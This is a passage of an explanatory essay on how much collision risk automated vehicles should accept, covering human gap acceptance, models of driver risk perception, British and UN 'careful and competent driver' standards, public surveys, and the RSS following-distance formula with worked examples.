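# Whether automated vehicles should take the same risks as human drivers

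## What it means for a machine to take risks like a human driver

An automated vehicle does all the driving within set conditions, such as the streets of one city, with no person needed to watch or take over. SAE International, the engineering society whose scale the industry uses, calls this Level 4. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) notes that by early 2026 the American company Waymo had opened its driverless taxis to the public in ten US cities. These taxis share the road with human drivers, pedestrians and cyclists. Like every driver, they need a risk tolerance, which is how much chance of a collision to accept in return for progress. People mostly settle theirs without thinking, but the designers of an automated vehicle have to choose one deliberately, and the obvious choice is to copy what people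 do.

A driver turning left on a green light without a green arrow must yield to oncoming cars and judge when a gap between them is long enough to cross. Traffic engineers call this gap acceptance. *Situation-Aware Left-Turning Connected and Automated Vehicle Operation at Signalized Intersections* (2019) cites a Californian study of 1,573 observations in which the median accepted gap was 6 seconds. About 15% of accepted gaps were shorter than 4.1 seconds, and a fifth were longer than 8.6. A car that waited for a ten-second gap would be safer on each turn, but on a busy road it might sit through several green lights with a queue behind it. In the 2019 paper's simulation, an automated car hit oncoming traffic whenever the gap was under 5 seconds. Many of the Californian drivers accepted shorter gaps than that, presumably because they accelerated harder or oncoming drivers slowed down.

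In *Quantifying drivers' comfort-zone and dread-zone boundaries*, Bärgman, Smith and Werneke (2015) had 22 employees of two Swedish car-industry firms turn left on a test track across the path of an inflatable car moving at 50 km/h. The experimenters shortened the available gap step by step until each driver refused to go first. They measured the time between the turning car clearing the shared patch of road and the inflatable car reaching it. That time is one measure of a safety margin, the spare time or distance left before a collision becomes unavoidable. At the tightest turn that drivers would make in comfort, the median was 2.26 seconds. It fell to 1.50 seconds when the experimenters told them to drive as if late for a job interview. Earlier researchers had treated anything under two seconds as critical.

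However cautious a car is, it takes some risk whenever it turns. *Safety Challenges for Autonomous Vehicles in the Absence of Connectivity* (2020) works through a left turn at 10 mph with part of the view blocked. The turn takes about three seconds, and an oncoming car can appear after it has begun. In the worst case, no evasive manoeuvre avoids the crash. A car can also wait too long. In *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?* (2023), a study of Tesla's driver-supervised system (which is not Level 4), one user described "a really nice break in traffic, and it doesn't go", after which three cars arrived.

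### Three things that matching can mean

A designer could interpret "matching human risk tolerance" in three ways. The vehicle could crash as often per mile as people do. It could keep the same gaps and clearances as people, which an observer could measure from the kerb. Or it could break traffic rules as readily as people do when the rules get in the way.

Matching a human driver's crash rate is different from matching the margins a human keeps, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose one car follows another at 50 km/h with a time headway of 2 seconds, meaning that it passes any given point 2 seconds after the car ahead. Michelaraki and Yannis count short headways among the main contributors to collisions, because they leave little time to respond when the vehicle ahead brakes. If a person needs 1.2 seconds to react and a machine needs 0.3, the machine has 0.9 seconds more to spare at the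 same headway and will hit the car in front less often. If its designers instead cut the headway to 1.1 seconds, the machine has only as much time to spare as the person did, and in this situation it should crash about as often. It now follows at 15 metres, measured from front bumper to front bumper, where the person kept 28. The first design matches the person's headway and the second matches the crash rate, but they would feel very different to the people in the car ahead.

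An automated vehicle can leave wide margins and still crash often. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source Level 4 driving system, at the University of Michigan. In 66% of simulated unprotected left turns, its behaviour before the point of conflict was "ultra-conservative", the most cautious of five grades. Over whole simulated trips, though, it crashed about three times per thousand miles, roughly 1,000 times the rate of an average human driver. The testers gave the software the true positions of everything around it, so faulty sensors cannot explain the result. Some of the crashes happened in roundabouts, where the system had right of way and braked for drivers pushing in only once they were in its path. The team acknowledge that Autoware may well drive worse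 than a commercial system, and its crash rate cannot be applied to the taxis now on the road.

Willingness to break rules varies separately from both. A car can keep generous distances and still cross a double yellow line to get around a stopped delivery truck. Chris Ludwick, a product director at Waymo, gave that example in *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025), saying that a human would go around and that Waymo's cars now do too. The change may be incomplete. *Double Parked Box Truck Confuses 20+ Waymos* (Herger, November 2026) describes a video of 23 Waymo cars lined up behind a van in San Francisco, apparently because a double solid line kept them from passing it, though a blogger's account of a video can't establish why they stayed there.

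### How people judge risk at the wheel

Most psychologists who model everyday driving think that drivers do not have a specific crash risk in mind, such as one crash per million turns, that a designer could look up and copy. *Testing Models of Driver Behaviour* (Lewis-Evans, 2012) reviews the two accounts that matter most here.

In Heikki Summala's multiple comfort zone model, drivers learn a set of margins, especially margins of time, and keep to them mostly by habit. While they keep these margins, they feel mildly comfortable and sense no risk. When a margin shrinks past a threshold, they feel uneasy, which warns them to back off. They adjust their driving only until it meets their goals, rather than seeking the best possible trade-off between speed and safety. Kolekar, Petermeijer and colleagues (2021), in *A risk field-based metric correlates with driver's perceived risk*, list four things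 that Summala thinks drivers keep above a minimum: safety margins, a smooth ride, obedience to the rules, and good progress. They set obedience aside, citing an earlier argument that automated vehicles would almost certainly follow the rules. That argument now looks premature, because Waymo vehicles have since crossed double yellow lines.

According to Ray Fuller's risk allostasis theory, driving is difficult when the demands of the road come close to what the driver can handle at that moment, and the driver loses control when demand exceeds capability. Drivers prefer a certain range of difficulty, which they sense as a feeling of risk, and they speed up or slow down to stay within it. ("Allostasis" means keeping a system stable by changing it.) The main evidence is an experiment in which Fuller, McHugh and Pender showed people videos of roads at speeds that rose in steps of 5 mph. Ratings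 of difficulty and felt risk both climbed steadily with speed, and the two had a correlation of 0.81. Estimates of the chance of a crash rose only beyond a certain speed, so the viewers felt more risk well before they thought a crash had become more likely.

Summala has objected that people asked to rate "risk" and "difficulty" may confuse the two words. Lewis-Evans adds that Fuller's theory is hard to refute because nobody has specified how wide the preferred range is. If a driver doesn't react to a change, one can always say the change was too small. The dispute over whether the feeling is always present or switches on at a threshold affects what a machine would have to copy from human drivers. On Summala's view, it would copy a list of minimum margins. Fuller's view, taken literally, would have it copy a level of strain. A machine with faster reactions would then drive faster and follow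 more closely until the task was as hard for it as it is for a person, which few passengers would want.

Drivers do not calculate a probability in either account, and the risk they accept changes with their mood. Bärgman and colleagues describe a comfort boundary that drivers cross only with an extra motive, such as being late, and a "dread" boundary beyond it that they will not willingly cross. Their hurried drivers rated the tighter turns as riskier and less comfortable, but said they were about as likely to make the same decision again as when they were relaxed, with no significant difference between the two. Summala and Näätänen argue in *The zero-risk theory and overtaking decisions* that as driving becomes habitual, the fear threshold shifts until drivers keep margins that are too short and perform dangerous manoeuvres without feeling any danger.

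Engineers have tried to turn such feelings into scores a computer can use. Kolekar and colleagues multiply how bad it would be to hit each object by how likely the driver thinks it is, and add up the results. They fitted the severity values to the way people drove, so the score has no direct link to accident statistics. When eight Nissan test drivers rode in an automated car and commented aloud, the score tracked their sense of risk very closely on bends (an r² of 0.98) and less well beside a parked van (0.59). *A new computational perceived risk model for automated vehicles* (He, Happee and Wang, 2024) bases its score on how difficult a collision would be to avoid, which is close to Fuller's idea. Scores like these could help a designer make a ride feel normal, but whether it is safe has to be calculated separately.

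### The case for driving like people and the case for more caution

Those who want human-like driving argue first that it is predictable. Everyone on the road has spent years learning what drivers do, and plans around it. A car that stops where no person would, or hesitates and then goes, breaks those expectations. Liu and colleagues point out that when an automated vehicle brakes hard, the car behind may run into it. Supporters are also concerned about traffic. Ludwick told Bindley that cars which are too passive become disruptive, and that making them "confidently assertive" was necessary for the service to grow in San Francisco. The Autopian's *Waymo Report Suggests Automated Vehicles Are Better At Avoiding Crashes Than Humans* describes a Waymo stuck at a green light while people kept crossing in front of it, sure that it would not move. A human driver would have crept forward, which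 the writer admits is technically dangerous but calls part of driving.

Supporters of human-like driving hope automated vehicles can drive the way people do but avoid most of the crashes, since software does not drink or look at a phone. Waymo's own figures, as Bindley reports them, show 91% fewer crashes with serious injury or worse than human drivers over 100 million driverless miles. This is strong evidence that the vehicles are safe, but much weaker evidence that driving assertively is safe. The Autopian reports that Waymo had driven 56.7 million of its driverless miles by the end of January 2025, before the shift to more assertive driving that San Franciscans were remarking on that autumn.

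The case for caution is that human safety margins are not worth copying. They suit people with slow reactions, and if Summala and Näätänen are right, practice has made them too thin even for those people. A machine also has none of the extra motives, such as hurry, that push a driver into a tighter gap. If it can react sooner, it could use all of that advantage for safety, and its makers need to justify using part of it to save time instead. The passenger saves the time, but much of the danger falls on pedestrians and cyclists, who never agreed to it. One pedestrian told Bindley he was "taken off guard" when a Waymo began accelerating as soon as he had cleared its front end. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises a CNN investigation that found close calls with pedestrians and cyclists alongside Waymo's lower rate of serious crashes. Creeping into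 a crosswalk is safe only if everybody in it has noticed the car, and a child or someone reading a phone may not have.

The disagreement is mostly about safety margins and traffic rules. Both sides want automated vehicles to crash less often than human drivers, but they differ over how much of that safety advantage to give up for smoother traffic. Testing several settings and counting the crashes might settle the question if other people went on behaving as before.

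Human drivers do not act the same way around automated vehicles as they do around each other. Changes in how people act when the vehicles or roads around them change are called behavioural adaptation, and they can offset a safety gain. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026) compared 706 cases of a human driver cutting in front of a Waymo with 3,172 cases of one cutting in front of another human driver. The median gap was 7.58 metres in front of the Waymo and 9.57 metres in front of the human driver. The difference is small relative to the spread of the data, but it remained when the researchers matched the cases for speed. They suggest that drivers have learned to expect a cautious response from the Waymo, though the records cannot prove that motive.

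Pedestrians may take advantage of cars that always stop. Read and Thompson, in *The autonomous vehicle is coming*, model crossing the road as a simple game. A pedestrian facing a human driver does best to wait, because the driver might not stop. If the car always stops, the pedestrian can walk out every time and the car has to wait. A more assertive car would give pedestrians more reason to wait, but it would do so by restoring some of the threat of being hit.

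## Choosing which human driver to compare with

"As safe as a human driver" could mean many things, because some people drive much more safely than others and the same person is far more dangerous drunk than sober. Anyone who sets a risk tolerance for an automated vehicle therefore needs a reference driver, a real or modelled human to compare it with. The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, which advise on law reform, considered three candidates in a joint report of January 2022: the average driver, a driver who is never at fault in a crash, and a competent and careful driver. Waymo has built a fourth, a computer model of a driver who never looks away from danger.

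### Four candidates

To beat the average driver, an automated vehicle needs fewer crashes per mile than the whole driving population has on similar roads. A good argument for this standard is that if each mile the machine drives replaces a mile of ordinary driving, any improvement on the average means fewer people hurt. But the average includes people who are drunk, distracted or otherwise impaired, as the Department for Transport points out in *Automated vehicles* (2026), a British government consultation. Suppose that impaired drivers cover 5% of all miles and crash ten times as often per mile as everyone else. The average crash rate is then 1.45 times the rate of an unimpaired driver (0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 10), so a sober, attentive person who switched to a vehicle that only matched the average would crash 45% more often on the same trips.

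Measuring the average is hard. Serious crashes are rare, so a company needs many millions of miles to distinguish a real difference between its fleet and human drivers from chance. The Department for Transport says that danger also varies between types of road and that some British police forces have had problems recording collisions. techUK, a trade body for technology companies, argues that comparisons with ordinary crash statistics will be "largely ineffective" until automated vehicles are as widespread as human-driven ones. That seems too strong, since Waymo's 100 million driverless miles allow a comparison in the cities where it operates. But a regulator has to decide before release, when a company has yet to drive most of those miles.

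A good average can also hide harm to particular groups. A fleet could prevent ten deaths among people in cars but cause three more among cyclists, and total deaths would still fall. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk for Automated Vehicle Safety* argues against judging these vehicles on net risk alone. Many of those who answered an earlier British call for evidence agreed. They wanted safety to improve for every group of road users, not just overall, according to the government's summary of the 80 responses, also titled *Automated vehicles* (2026).

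One possible standard is a driver who never causes a crash through their own fault. Plenty of people go decades without causing one, but a large fleet can cover more miles in a week than a person does in a lifetime, so for a fleet this standard comes close to demanding no blameworthy crashes at all. Investigators would have to measure it one crash at a time by deciding who was to blame, as insurers and courts do now. This test is fair to a vehicle that a speeding driver hits at a red light, but it gives designers little reason to avoid crashes that other people start. For example, it might have excused Autoware for braking late in roundabouts, because Autoware had right of way. It might also excuse a vehicle that brakes sharply for no good reason, because the driver behind should have left room to stop.

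A competent and careful driver has the necessary skill and uses it all the time. When the UK government first proposed this standard, it noted that current law already requires people to drive competently and carefully, and that a driver who does so is safer than the average. The standard excludes drunk and distracted drivers, and an examiner can apply it before a vehicle's release by watching how the vehicle drives. Its weakness is that nobody has defined it precisely. Some respondents to the call for evidence said that even the case law on careless and dangerous driving contains no absolute standard. The closest to a numerical definition was a proposal from respondents that automated vehicles should perceive a hazard and respond in less than 1.6 seconds, which they said courts treat as a reasonable time for a person. For systems that keep a car in its lane, the Dutch vehicle authority,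 RDW, is considering a more concrete definition based on a driver good enough to enter training as a driving examiner.

Waymo's model of an attentive human driver is called NIEON, for a driver who is not impaired and always has eyes on the conflict. Engineers take a dangerous situation, such as another car running a red light, and estimate when an attentive person would realise that something was wrong, how long that person would take to react, and how they would brake or steer. They then simulate the automated system in the same situation and compare the results. In 2022 Waymo did this with a small set of reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, all started by a driver other than the one being simulated. NIEON avoided 62.5% of them and Waymo's system avoided 75%.

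This test is demanding because no real person is always looking in the right place. Engineers can also repeat it exactly before a vehicle carries anyone. But it covers only what happens after a conflict begins. A careful driver who sees a ball roll out between parked cars slows down before there is a child to react to, and the test doesn't measure that. The result also depends on the reaction times and braking that the engineers put into the model, and slower reactions make the test easier to pass. Someone has to check the model against real drivers who are known to be careful, but there is no agreed way to identify them. The Department for Transport says only that an ideal driver of this kind "may resemble" a careful and competent one, under some definitions.

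### How Britain chose

Everyone who responded to the Law Commissions agreed that automated vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general, but they agreed on little else. Some thought all three options for the standard were too low. The Commissions left the choice to ministers and recommended a law requiring them to publish a standard. The government then proposed using the competent and careful driver as the standard. In its consultation, 56% of respondents supported this and 39% opposed it.

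The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets careful and competent human drivers as the comparison. It requires the transport secretary to write a statement of safety principles with two aims. Authorised automated vehicles should be at least as safe as those drivers, which leaves ministers free to set a higher standard, and roads in Great Britain should be safer with the vehicles than without them.

In the draft statement of 17 June 2026, they chose not to. It asks vehicles only to equal such drivers, and it lists ten principles. An automated vehicle should:

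- follow traffic law and the Highway Code, the official guide to British road rules
- stay under control at all times
- predict hazards and respond to them early
- adapt to the road and the weather
- behave predictably
- improve road safety for everyone
- interact safely with all road users, particularly the most vulnerable
- interact safely with the emergency services
- drive itself only within the limits of its design
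- suit the place where it operates

Two of these principles do more to define the reference driver than the phrase "careful and competent" does. Under the last principle, any comparison with human drivers should use data that represent British drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and obey the rules, which excludes the average driver. Under the principle on safety for everyone, vehicles should avoid a disproportionate increase in risk to any group, such as cyclists, even if people in cars become safer.

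The department gives several reasons for not going above careful and competent. Nobody had defined a higher standard in terms a regulator could measure, and respondents described one with many of the same behaviours they had listed for careful and competent driving. A higher standard would also add to what the new UN rules require, which the department thinks would slow authorisation and delay the safety benefits. How much that delay matters depends on how safe the vehicles waiting for approval are. If they are as safe as Waymo's crash record suggests its vehicles are, each year of waiting means injuries that they could have prevented. If some are much worse, a stricter standard might mostly keep those off the road. The department acknowledges that Waymo's results may not hold for other operators or in Britain.

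One respondent raised a different objection, that a higher standard could lead people who found automated vehicles too cautious to drive more aggressively. Drivers at a workshop in rural Norfolk had a similar worry about cars that follow every rule rigidly. This is a reasonable objection to making vehicles safer by having them leave bigger gaps and wait longer. It is a weaker objection to a higher standard in general, because a vehicle could also exceed the human standard by noticing hazards sooner and braking earlier while keeping the same gaps as everyone else, which seems unlikely to annoy anyone.

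Some people wanted a numerical standard instead, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, or performance equal to that of the safest few per cent of them. The department decided against this because British trials will be too small to give statistically significant results for some time, and because crash counts arrive too late to help with authorisation. It proposes to judge behaviour, on the view that if each vehicle behaves like a careful and competent driver, the fleet will be as safe as such a driver.

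Inferring safety from behaviour is the weakest part of the plan. Autoware's left turns also looked very cautious, despite its dismal crash rate. An examiner can only judge the situations that come up in the exam. As a check, the Act also requires ministers to assess each year how the vehicles perform on the road. The principles were still in draft when the consultation closed on 9 September 2026.

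### The UN rules, and why the United States has no equivalent

On 24 June 2026, a week after the British draft appeared, the UN forum that harmonises vehicle regulations adopted two sets of rules for automated driving. *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026) explains that there are two because they fall under separate international agreements. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement among countries where officials approve a vehicle before sale, including Japan and the members of the European Union, and it binds the countries that apply it. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement that also includes the United States, Canada and China, and each country decides whether to write the regulation into national law. Under both, a vehicle must be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver", which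 is the British phrase with the adjectives in reverse order.

The UN text introduces this driver only "as a general concept" and gives no reaction time or crash rate. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's briefing on the draft, says that manufacturers must instead present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is safe enough to sell. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a page on a site that tracks vehicle regulation, collects reports of the forum's sessions. In those reports, Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, explained that the rules rely more on the safety case, the company's safety management and monitoring after release than on pass-or-fail tests.

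Manufacturers therefore have considerable freedom to choose their reference driver. Under draft guidance summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, they should explain how they arrived at the competent and careful driver and how they allowed for national differences. They may use a modelled reference driver, a set of expected behaviours, or both, and no approach is presumed to be better. One company could compare its cars with something like NIEON while another used a sample of ordinary sober motorists, and both could say they had met the standard. The authority reviewing the safety case would have to notice the difference. The forum may adopt the guidance in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

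The UN drafters dealt with excessive caution separately, in a provision on unreasonable disruption of traffic. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) summarises a British proposal on how to read it. Under that proposal, waiting at an unprotected turn would count as normal interaction, even though other drivers may have to adjust their speed. A car that lets a few short gaps pass would therefore not break the rule, but the summary gives no limit on how many.

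Accounts differ on when the rules take effect. UN News (2026) reported in June that they would take effect in roughly a month, and Sandhu and colleagues expected the global technical regulation to do so about a month after formal notification. The Department for Transport expected the regulation for type approval, No. 185, to come into force in early 2027. The formal notice from the United Nations (2026) sets the timetable for No. 185. It is dated 30 July 2026 and gives countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation enters into force on adoption, at about the end of January 2027. The global technical regulation has no legal force in any country until that country acts on it.

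American federal law does not define a reference driver. Federal safety standards cover the vehicle and its equipment, such as brakes, lights and airbags, so an automated car could meet them all and still drive badly. Manufacturers certify their own compliance. The states, which license drivers and write traffic law, have judged whether people drive well enough. That division worked while every car had a human driver, but a computer that drives is both the equipment and the driver. *Technical Translation Research* (2025), from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, examines how 81 existing federal standards fit such vehicles and the difficulty that unconventional designs may have in showing that they conform.

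The UN rules could change this, though slowly. In January 2026, NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) invited comments on the draft global regulation, including on how the American position might relate to future domestic action. Countries in the 1998 agreement are expected to begin the process of adopting such a regulation, in whole or in part, but if a country decides it cannot do so, it only has to give its reasons in writing. The June vote gave American regulators a text they could use, but it did not oblige any company in the United States to meet the human standard in it.

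### What the public and passengers want

The UK Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026) reports on six workshops with 84 people in Leicester, Stirling and rural Norfolk, with drivers and non-drivers meeting separately. Before the workshops, 37.9% of those surveyed thought "careful and competent" was a reasonable benchmark for automated vehicles, and 44.8% were unsure. Afterwards, 72.6% thought it was reasonable. The share who agreed that one standard could apply to both people and machines rose from 55% to 89%.

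Much of that change seems to have come from how the organisers explained the phrase. They showed participants a graph that placed careful and competent driving above the average, and people accepted the benchmark only once they understood this. Most thought the average driver was too low a standard, but they never agreed on how far above average it should be. One participant thought half of all drivers were careful and competent, while others wanted the phrase to mean the top 5%. The researchers recommend criteria that tie it to "the very best drivers". The workshops are good evidence that people want something better than average, but not that the public supports the level British ministers have in mind, which no one has specified. The sample also wasn't meant to represent the country.

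The groups also wanted different kinds of driving. Rural drivers wanted cars to cross road markings when a safe manoeuvre required it and not to frustrate others by being too cautious. Rural non-drivers wanted the cars to follow the Highway Code very closely, and non-drivers in Stirling wanted them to drive more slowly than people do. These differences are roughly what one would expect if people judge cars by how they usually encounter them, from inside or on foot, and they mean that any account of what the public wants depends on which groups are consulted.

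People tend to say that automated vehicles should be much safer than human drivers. Peng Liu, Run Yang and Zhigang Xu surveyed people in China for *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?* (2019) and concluded that self-driving vehicles would need to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones to be equally accepted. In Britain, the consultancy DG Cities found that setting a higher standard than that of a careful and competent driver could significantly raise public support.

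Such answers are hard to turn into a standard because most people do not know how dangerous driving is now. In DG Cities' *Safety drives public support of automated vehicles*, 92% of respondents underestimated how many people were killed or seriously injured on UK roads in 2023. Their average guess was 11,402, less than half the official figure. Someone who believes the roads are half as dangerous as they are, and asks for a car four times as safe as a human driver, is picturing a car eight times as safe as human drivers actually are. If told the true figure, they might still ask for a car four times as safe, or they might ask for one eight times as safe to keep the level of risk they had pictured. Researchers cannot learn which from a survey that asks only how many times safer the car should be.

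Passengers may not want a car that drives the way they do. For *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car to Drive Like You?* (2017), Basu and colleagues recorded people driving in a simulator and later had them ride in simulated automated cars with different styles, including their own. The riders preferred a significantly more defensive style than their own. They also tended to prefer whichever style they believed was theirs, but they were often wrong about which one it was. If a company offered a "drive like me" setting that copied each customer's actual following distances and speeds, many customers would get a rougher ride than they expected. Asking customers to describe their driving would produce a more cautious car, which passengers would probably like better, though the study did not examine what drivers behind the car would prefer.

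## Turning a level of risk into speeds, gaps and yielding

The phrase "careful and competent" doesn't specify a following distance, but an automated vehicle needs one whenever it follows a truck. Engineers can supply it by writing a rule with a minimum gap, by having software weigh risk against progress, or by training software on recordings of people driving. One vehicle can use all three methods. Each method sets how much risk the vehicle accepts, though the engineers may not have chosen that level deliberately.

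### A minimum following distance

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) introduced a rule called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS, in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. They worked at Mobileye, which develops driving technology, and wanted a rule that engineers could prove safe because they thought road testing was impractical. They estimated that a company would have to drive about 30 billion miles to show that its car makes a fatal error no more than once in a billion hours, and would have to start again whenever it changed the planning software.

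The rule deals with a worst case. The car in front brakes hard. The car behind speeds up until it responds, and then brakes less hard than the car in front. To avoid a collision, it needs a gap of at least

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + ρa)²/(2b_min) − v_f²/(2b_max)

where:

- d is the distance from the front of the rear car to the back of the front car
- v is the speed of the rear car, and v_f the speed of the front car
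- ρ (rho) is the rear car's response time
- a is the most the rear car might accelerate during that time
- b_min is the least hard the rear car will brake once it responds
- b_max is the hardest the front car might brake

The minimum gap d is the rear car's stopping distance minus the front car's, or zero if the result is negative. The rear car covers vρ + ½aρ² before it responds and (v + ρa)²/(2b_min) while braking. The front car covers v_f²/(2b_max). Whenever the gap falls below d, the rear car must brake at b_min or harder after its response time, until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that always does this will never hit the one in front, provided that the front car doesn't brake harder than b_max or roll backwards.

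Suppose both cars are travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h), with a = 2 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s². A person might respond in 1 second and brake at 4 m/s². That person covers 16 metres before responding and 36 while braking, and the front car takes 14 metres to stop, so the minimum gap is about 38 metres. A machine that responds in 0.3 seconds and brakes at 6 m/s² needs a gap of about 11 metres.

| Rear car | ρ (s) | b_min (m/s²) | Minimum gap (m) | Gap in seconds |
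|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 1.0 | 4 | 38 | 2.5 |
| Faster response only | 0.3 | 4 | 21 | 1.4 |
| Harder braking only | 1.0 | 6 | 26 | 1.7 |
| Machine with both | 0.3 | 6 | 11 | 0.7 |

The same proof covers all four rows, so the risk tolerance must be in the assumed values, as the paper recognises. If b_max were infinite, the car would treat every vehicle ahead as if it could stop instantly, and the person in the example would need a gap of 52 metres. The paper says traffic could not flow normally on that assumption. A low b_max allows shorter gaps, but some real cars will then brake harder than the proof allows. If the front car braked at 9 m/s² rather than 8, the machine following at 11 metres could hit it at about 16 km/h. The paper calls for regulators to set reasonable values and accepts that a robot could have a shorter response time and harder braking than a person.

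Regulators' existing numbers allow a wide range of gaps. UN Regulation No. 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) takes from it a reaction time of 0.75 seconds, maximum braking of 6 m/s² and an assumed 7 m/s² for the other car. With the same speeds and acceleration as before, the RSS formula then gives a gap of 18 metres. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) describes another model named after the same regulation, which brakes equally hard but after only 0.35 seconds. That would reduce the gap to 10 metres. These distances compare only the assumptions, because the regulation's models use their own formulas.

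Fitting the values to human driving does not settle what they should be either. According to *VLM-CASE* (2026), studies that did so found that values matching average behaviour may be too lax in bad conditions and needlessly cautious in good ones. *Counterfactual Closing-Acceleration Risk* (2026), which proposes a measure of risk in car-following, treats reaction time and both cars' braking as assumptions. It tries three values of each, giving 27 combinations, and draws no conclusion that depends on a single choice. If a company published its following distances for a range of assumptions in this way, regulators could see how much its safety case depended on what it assumed about other cars' braking.

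### The driver behind

The machine can follow at 11 metres only if it is ready to brake at 6 m/s², and the driver behind must then respond to that braking. By the same formula, the person in the example needs 24 metres behind a car that brakes at 4 m/s² and 33 metres behind one that brakes at 6. A two-second gap, or 30 metres, is therefore more than enough behind the first car but could lead to a crash behind the second in the worst case. The harder braking protects the machine and the car in front, but it shifts some of the risk to a slower-reacting human behind.

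RSS does not treat this as the machine's fault, because it makes the rear driver responsible for the gap. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues don't ask a front car to speed up when somebody approaches fast from behind, because the front car might have to brake for the car ahead at the same moment. That is a good reason not to require acceleration, but the machine could also help the driver behind by leaving more room in front of itself. If it kept the person's 38 metres and still responded in 0.3 seconds, it would have to brake at only about 2.6 m/s² in the same emergency. This is a strong argument for using a machine's faster reactions to brake more gently rather than to follow more closely.

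Park, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Individualizable Risk Assessment Map for Planning Automated Vehicle Behaviors Respecting Perceived Safety*, also warn that short gaps and abrupt lane changes may be physically safe for a vehicle with good sensors and brakes but threaten nearby drivers, especially older or impaired ones, who may panic. They propose mapping the risk that each nearby driver perceives, with the map stretching towards a vehicle that is closing in. They simulated lane changes at 25 m/s with steering angles of 2.5 and 5 degrees, and the sharper turn cut into the map of the car being overtaken. They allow for nervous and relaxed drivers but assume that every vehicle broadcasts its driver's preferences, which ordinary cars do not do.

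### Speeds and merging

The assumptions that set a following distance can also set a speed. Suppose a parked van hides the pavement until a car is 15 metres away, and a pedestrian could step out from behind it. A driver who takes a second to respond and brakes at 4 m/s² can stop in time from about 28 km/h. An automated car that responds in 0.3 seconds and brakes at 6 m/s² can stop from about 42 km/h. Both follow the rule that a car should always be able to stop for what might appear, but the pedestrian would find the second car more alarming and would be hurt far more badly if its brakes or sensors underperformed.

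When a car merges, its planner also needs assumptions about how other people will respond. Mobileye's *Implementing the RSS Model on NHTSA Pre-Crash Scenarios* explains that a car on a side road should normally be able to stop before entering a road with priority. If it is already entering and can't stop, the driver with priority has to brake, on the principle that right of way "is given and not taken". The gap is safe if that driver could respond in time even to the merging car suddenly stopping.

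Suppose an automated car pulls out at 5 m/s in front of someone driving at 15 m/s. With the values for human drivers used above, it needs a gap of 51 metres. If the other driver takes 1.5 seconds to respond, the gap rises to 64 metres. A company can therefore make its cars merge more assertively by assuming that other people react quickly. Mobileye argues that RSS allows an assertive driving style without giving up a conservative approach to blame. That may be right about blame, but a driver who reacts more slowly than the company assumed could still crash.

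RSS is close to a mathematical version of the never-at-fault driver the Law Commissions considered, but one of its five basic rules requires a car to avoid any accident it can without causing another. When someone cuts in too closely, Mobileye expects its car to brake moderately even though the other driver created the danger.

### Weighing risk against progress

RSS sorts situations into safe and dangerous. Many planners instead use a cost function, which scores each possible manoeuvre. The software generates candidate paths for the next few seconds and estimates the chance of a collision on each, how much harm the collision would do, and how long the path would take. It multiplies each quantity by a weight, adds the results and picks the path with the lowest total. Most planners also include terms for comfort and traffic law.

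In a hypothetical left turn, a car has a one-in-a-million chance of a collision if it goes now and a one-in-five-million chance if it waits ten seconds for a better gap. If the designers treat one collision as equal to 10 million seconds of delay, the extra risk of going now equals 8 seconds of delay. That is less than the 10 seconds saved, so the car goes. If they treat a collision as equal to 20 million seconds, the extra risk equals 16 seconds, and the car waits. The switch from going to waiting comes at 12.5 million seconds, or about 145 days of delay per collision. Any weights the designers choose for collisions and delay imply a figure of this kind, even if they never write it down.

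This method lets people inspect the exchange rate and argue about it, but nobody can measure a one-in-a-million chance from a few seconds of traffic. Engineers therefore use substitutes, such as the time left before two paths meet, and often adjust them until the driving looks normal, which reintroduces human safety margins. *Spatial-temporal risk field-based coupled dynamic-static driving risk assessment and trajectory planning* (2025) describes a planner with a ceiling on allowable risk, for stretches of road where traffic joining the road crosses traffic leaving it. Raising the ceiling makes the car more aggressive, and setting it at 3 on the planner's scale makes the car so conservative that it loses efficiency. The team calibrated the model on a large set of recordings of real drivers, so its balanced setting depends on how those people drove.

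A cost function also has to assign a weight to each person's harm. A car that moves left to give a cyclist more room puts its own passenger at more risk from oncoming traffic. In *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, Krügel and Uhl (2024) showed a representative sample of Germans interactive pictures of ordinary traffic and asked how an automated vehicle should drive. The answers differed significantly from what simply avoiding collisions would require, and participants were willing to take some risk themselves for the benefit of other road users. People may be less generous when choosing a taxi than when answering a survey. Still, the result gives designers little justification for counting only the passenger's safety.

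### Learning from human drivers

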